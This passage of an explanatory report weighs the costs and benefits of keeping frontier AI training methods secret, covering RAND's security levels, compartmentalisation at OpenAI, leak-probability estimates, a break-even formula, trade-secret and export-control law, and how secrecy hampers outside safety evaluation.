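- At ISL2, Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of the part Chen needs.
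- At ISL3, an authorised researcher writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged material before.
- At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a unique marker, and her computer tracks any document she makes from it.
- At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her on a storage device under a two-person rule.

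A spy who stole everything in Chen's compartment at ISL5 would get the summary but would need a separate operation to get the recipe. But Chen gets an answer only to the question she thought to ask, so she might miss a part of the recipe that would solve a problem of her own.

### Why strictness costs more for methods than for weights

Most staff can work with a model without seeing its weights, but people who use a training method usually have to know what it is. A two-person rule for copying weights might affect a small operations team a few times a month, while a similar rule for methods would affect ordinary conversations between researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security at the top levels to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights.

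A company also has to decide how to divide its many methods into compartments. It might separate network design from data processing, or general techniques from those that could help someone build a weapon. Any boundary will cut some researchers off from work related to their own.

RAND's experts agreed that methods need sophisticated compartmentalisation and that personnel security deserves heavy investment. They also agreed on most of what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states.

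The experts also argued about security measures that would slow research. Most experts on both sides accepted that security was needed and that strong measures would slow the work. They differed over whether the benefit justified the slowdown in a particular company, which depends on how valuable its secrets are.

RAND's researchers decline to settle that question, saying the answer depends on how much harm a method could enable, how likely others are to discover it, what competitors are doing, and how fast AI ought to advance. They also consider it an open question whether the spread of a generally useful method harms society, even if it hurts the company that invented it.

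### Whether secrecy destroys the lead it protects

Brundage thinks extreme secrecy could do more harm than any theft. He contrasts AI research, which depends on conversation, access and constant change, with maintaining a decades-old nuclear weapon system whose design is settled. If secrecy stops the research that produces a company's lead, the company will soon have nothing left to protect. For this reason, he calls the downside of some extreme measures "potentially infinite". Annoyed researchers can also leave for a nearby competitor or another country.

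ISL5 would make the loss of talent especially severe. RAND's version limits the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. An American company that applied this rule to all its research would exclude many of the people who created its lead, while applying it to one project would exclude only the foreigners who would have worked on that project.

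In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The restrictions, which were later lifted, applied to using the models rather than knowing the methods behind them. A similar restriction on research would be much harder for a company to cope with.

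OpenAI's experience is the best public evidence of the burdens compartments place on an AI company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a system called "tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI also added fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, kept some systems off outside networks, and blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems.

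OpenAI had used tenting for o1, and the secrecy seems to have held for the ten months between the first news reports and the release. But tenting slowed work and reduced collaboration between teams. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but said the company later learned to give people access to only the parts they needed.

This evidence comes from one company and a few anonymous sources, and nobody can tell how much sooner o1 would have appeared without the restrictions. Still, OpenAI was among the first to develop a major new method while compartmentalising it, so compartmentalisation alone doesn't necessarily lead to Brundage's worst case, though OpenAI's measures fell well short of ISL5.

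### Aschenbrenner's case for accepting the friction

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner responds to the objection that security would slow research. He argues that the United States would keep most of its lead if security slowed its research by 10 per cent, but would have no lead if China stole everything at once.

Whether secrecy preserves a company's lead depends on how much it slows the company's own research. Suppose a company has a six-month lead over a rival that does its own research at full speed. With a 10 per cent slowdown, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so secrecy could preserve some lead for five years. With a 50 per cent slowdown, the figure Brundage calls untenable, the lead would be gone in one year even if nothing leaked.

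Neither writer offers a measurement of how much security slows research. Brundage says most individual measures would slow it by much less than half, and that the danger is in adopting them all at once. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 10 per cent looks low for the programme he wants, in which all researchers would work in rooms built for classified information, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. His programme is close to ISL5, which RAND expects to change how a company operates.

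His comparison also assumes that all secrets leak immediately under ordinary security and that none leak under strict security. The ten months of secrecy around o1 suggest that the first assumption is too pessimistic, and RAND's experts would be unlikely to accept the second. Even a rival that stole every method would still be short of chips.

Aschenbrenner next argues that each company spends too little on security because it pays the whole cost while the country shares the benefit. This is convincing when several companies know the same method. Suppose five companies know it and each has a 20 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one leaks it is 67 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 61 per cent, but if all five do so, it falls to 23 per cent. A company that acted alone would slow its own research for very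 little national benefit.

The argument is weaker for a method that only one company knows. That company already has a commercial reason to guard it, because a leak would help its American rivals too. OpenAI limited which employees had access to information about o1, though no law required it to.

Aschenbrenner also points to quantitative trading firms, which make money from secret strategies. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This evidence is second-hand, and he would be less likely to hear about firms whose strategies leaked. Secrecy is also easier for trading firms because they don't sell a product that shows customers what the secret method can do. OpenAI did so when it released o1. Many trading firms can also use long non-compete clauses, which are unenforceable in California,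 where several leading AI companies are based. The example does show that a business can thrive even when its staff know valuable secrets.

Aschenbrenner gives the example of Enrico Fermi, who found in 1940 that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for use in developing a bomb. Colleagues persuaded Fermi not to publish. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project turned to heavy water. According to Aschenbrenner, Fermi's paper would have exposed the mistake. A single result can therefore be worth hiding, but secrecy worked here because the Germans also made an error and didn't correct it.

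Finally, he warns that a government will eventually impose strict security in a hurry, which would disrupt research more than a gradual start would. RAND's researchers agree that some measures, including secure buildings and vetting systems, take years to prepare. But a company can put both of these in place without yet applying the strictest rules to all its researchers.

### How many people need to know

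Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough, even if more need the general idea. The company could then vet and monitor that small group closely.

Dean (2025) gives a more detailed estimate in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. Dean expected about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have access in 2026 to more than a tenth of its most important recent secrets. This doesn't contradict Aschenbrenner, since a company has many breakthroughs at once and different people know different ones.

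The number matters because each person might be working for a foreign state. Dean assumes that 0.5 to 1 per cent of people with access are leaking secrets, and says the lower rate roughly matches the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If each person's risk is independent, the chance of at least one leaker is:

| People who know the secret | If 0.5% leak | If 1% leak |
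|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Cutting access from 2,000 people to 200 would inconvenience most of the staff, and a leak would still be more likely than not. Strict secrecy is much more promising when only about 20 people have access. But limiting the details to a small group leaves the general idea exposed, and the idea is a large part of the value of something like the transformer.

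Dean makes separate forecasts for weights and methods. A company meets a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing a frontier model within two months. For methods, it must have the same chance of keeping the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most valuable from the past month.

In the forecast, American companies reach level 3 security for weights in 2026, largely by restricting fast connections out of their data centres. China steals an advanced model in early 2027, and a government-backed effort then raises weight security to level 5. Going from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year. Methods remain much more exposed. Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important ones, and did not expect companies to stop a $1 million operation in 2026. He expected American methods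 to reach level 5 security in 2028.

The part about weights has held up fairly well so far, since reported assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 in December 2026. For methods, Dean expected companies to restrict access to about 200 people and then 100, which would be feasible because AI would be doing most of the research. But in late 2026 people still supplied most of the ideas at OpenAI, so restricting access that much would probably slow its progress a great deal.

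### A rule for deciding

A developer can compare the two sides of the dispute for one method at a time. Strict protection is worthwhile when

*G* × *T* × Δ*p* > *C*

*G* is the monthly gain that secrecy would deny a thief, valued at what the developer would pay to prevent it. *T* is the method's shelf life in months. Δ*p* is how much strict protection lowers the chance of a leak, and *C* is the cost of slower research.

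The numbers below are invented. In this example, a month of one researcher's work, including compute, is worth $500,000. For the new paradigm, keeping colleagues out also delays the finished product by a month, which costs $100 million.

| | One-sentence training trick | Large training codebase | New paradigm that 20 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain denied per month | $2 million | $20 million | $100 million |
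| Shelf life | 6 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Chance of a leak, without and with strict protection | 70%, 60% | 30%, 10% | 50%, 20% |
| Expected benefit | $1.2 million | $48 million | $300 million |
| People slowed, and by how much | 500 by 2% | 300 by 1% | 20 by 30% |
| Cost of slower research | $30 million | $18 million | $130 million |
| Strict protection worthwhile? | No | Yes | Yes |

The trick is worth a total of $12 million to a thief, so even a perfect guarantee of secrecy would not be worth $30 million. The developer should rely on ordinary good practice and assume that rivals will learn the trick.

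The codebase is worth protecting at about ISL3. Nobody can memorise it, so a thief would have to copy it, and the developer can make that harder by keeping it on company machines, blocking USB drives and watching for unusual copying. The monitoring has to be good, since Linwei Ding evaded immediate detection at Google by pasting material into a notes app and exporting it as PDFs. Moving up to ISL4 would be a mistake on these numbers. If it cut the chance of a leak from 10 to 5 per cent but slowed the engineers by 10 per cent instead of 1, it would add $12 million in benefits but $162 million in costs.

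The paradigm justifies strict rules because it is valuable and few people have to follow them. This result depends heavily on how long the method would stay secret. If a rival would discover it independently after three months, the benefit falls to $90 million, which is less than the cost of the delay alone. The developer should relax the rules once a product release or a rival's paper reveals the method.

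Strict secrecy works best early, while only one company has the paradigm. If five companies had it and each paid $130 million for protection, they would spend $650 million for a benefit of about $450 million, assuming the leak rates from the five-company example.

The chance of a leak is the hardest figure to estimate, so it helps to calculate how much security measures would have to reduce it to break even. The break-even reduction is 7.5 percentage points for the codebase and 13 for the paradigm. A security team may be able to judge whether its measures achieve at least that much even if it can't estimate the exact reduction. The formula assumes that a leak would happen at the start of the secret's shelf life. If it could happen at any time, the average benefit would be about half as large, which would not change any of the three answers.

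A government may put a higher value on *G* than a company does, because it also counts the military value of a method to a rival state. If the government wants stricter protection than the company would choose, it has a reason to share the cost.

### What the law can add

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen methods in federal court. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the method secret, so confidentiality agreements and access controls also help in a lawsuit. The law does not stop a rival from discovering the same method independently or working it out from a product it obtained legally. A court also cannot use the act to bar people from a new job merely because of what they know.

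A non-compete clause could keep a departing researcher from joining a rival until a method had lost its value. California has long refused to enforce most such clauses, so companies there must rely on confidentiality agreements and on paying people enough to stay. This policy also lets companies hire experienced staff from one another, which speeds up research across the industry but also spreads secrets.

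On 16 October 2026, China published draft export controls on 40 technologies. Companies could not export 14 of them at all and would need a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that these include both weights and source code above certain thresholds, so the draft covers some methods as well as finished models. One threshold is two trillion weights. Another is 10²⁶ calculations, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

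The controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the draft came out. They must register when they sell or license a technology abroad, or put it under foreign ownership or control. These triggers do not clearly cover an engineer who takes a foreign job and remembers how a model was trained, although the ministry can add others.

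### What secrecy costs outsiders and safety research

When a company hides its methods, outsiders also find it harder to check whether its models are safe. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, partly because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take information to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

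Facts about how a company trained a model may be both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging its risks. Anthropic said that Reuters' account did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

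Computer security researchers have long faced a similar conflict, and Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, explain why the field distrusts systems that rely on attackers not knowing how they work. Hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and it prevents outside experts from helping to fix it. This is a strong argument against hiding how a model's safeguards work. The argument is weaker for a trick that only makes training cheaper, because the purpose of keeping it secret is to stop rivals from copying it, not to keep attackers out of a system.

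Secrecy also holds back researchers outside the companies. Leading developers used to attract academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that some had begun telling staff to stop. University researchers, who already had too little compute, lost access to much of what the companies were learning. Strict compartments could create the same problem inside a company if safety staff can't see how colleagues trained the model they are testing.

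Aschenbrenner thinks secrecy helps safety, because a lead of a year or two would give developers time to solve problems they would have to rush past with a lead of a month or two. That benefit depends on the company using the time well, which outsiders can't easily verify if the company keeps them out. A developer can reduce this conflict between secrecy and oversight by admitting some safety staff and outside evaluators to its strictest compartments. Each could leak the secret, but even at the higher of Dean's two rates, adding two people to a group of 20 raises the chance that it includes a leaker only from 18 to 20 per cent.
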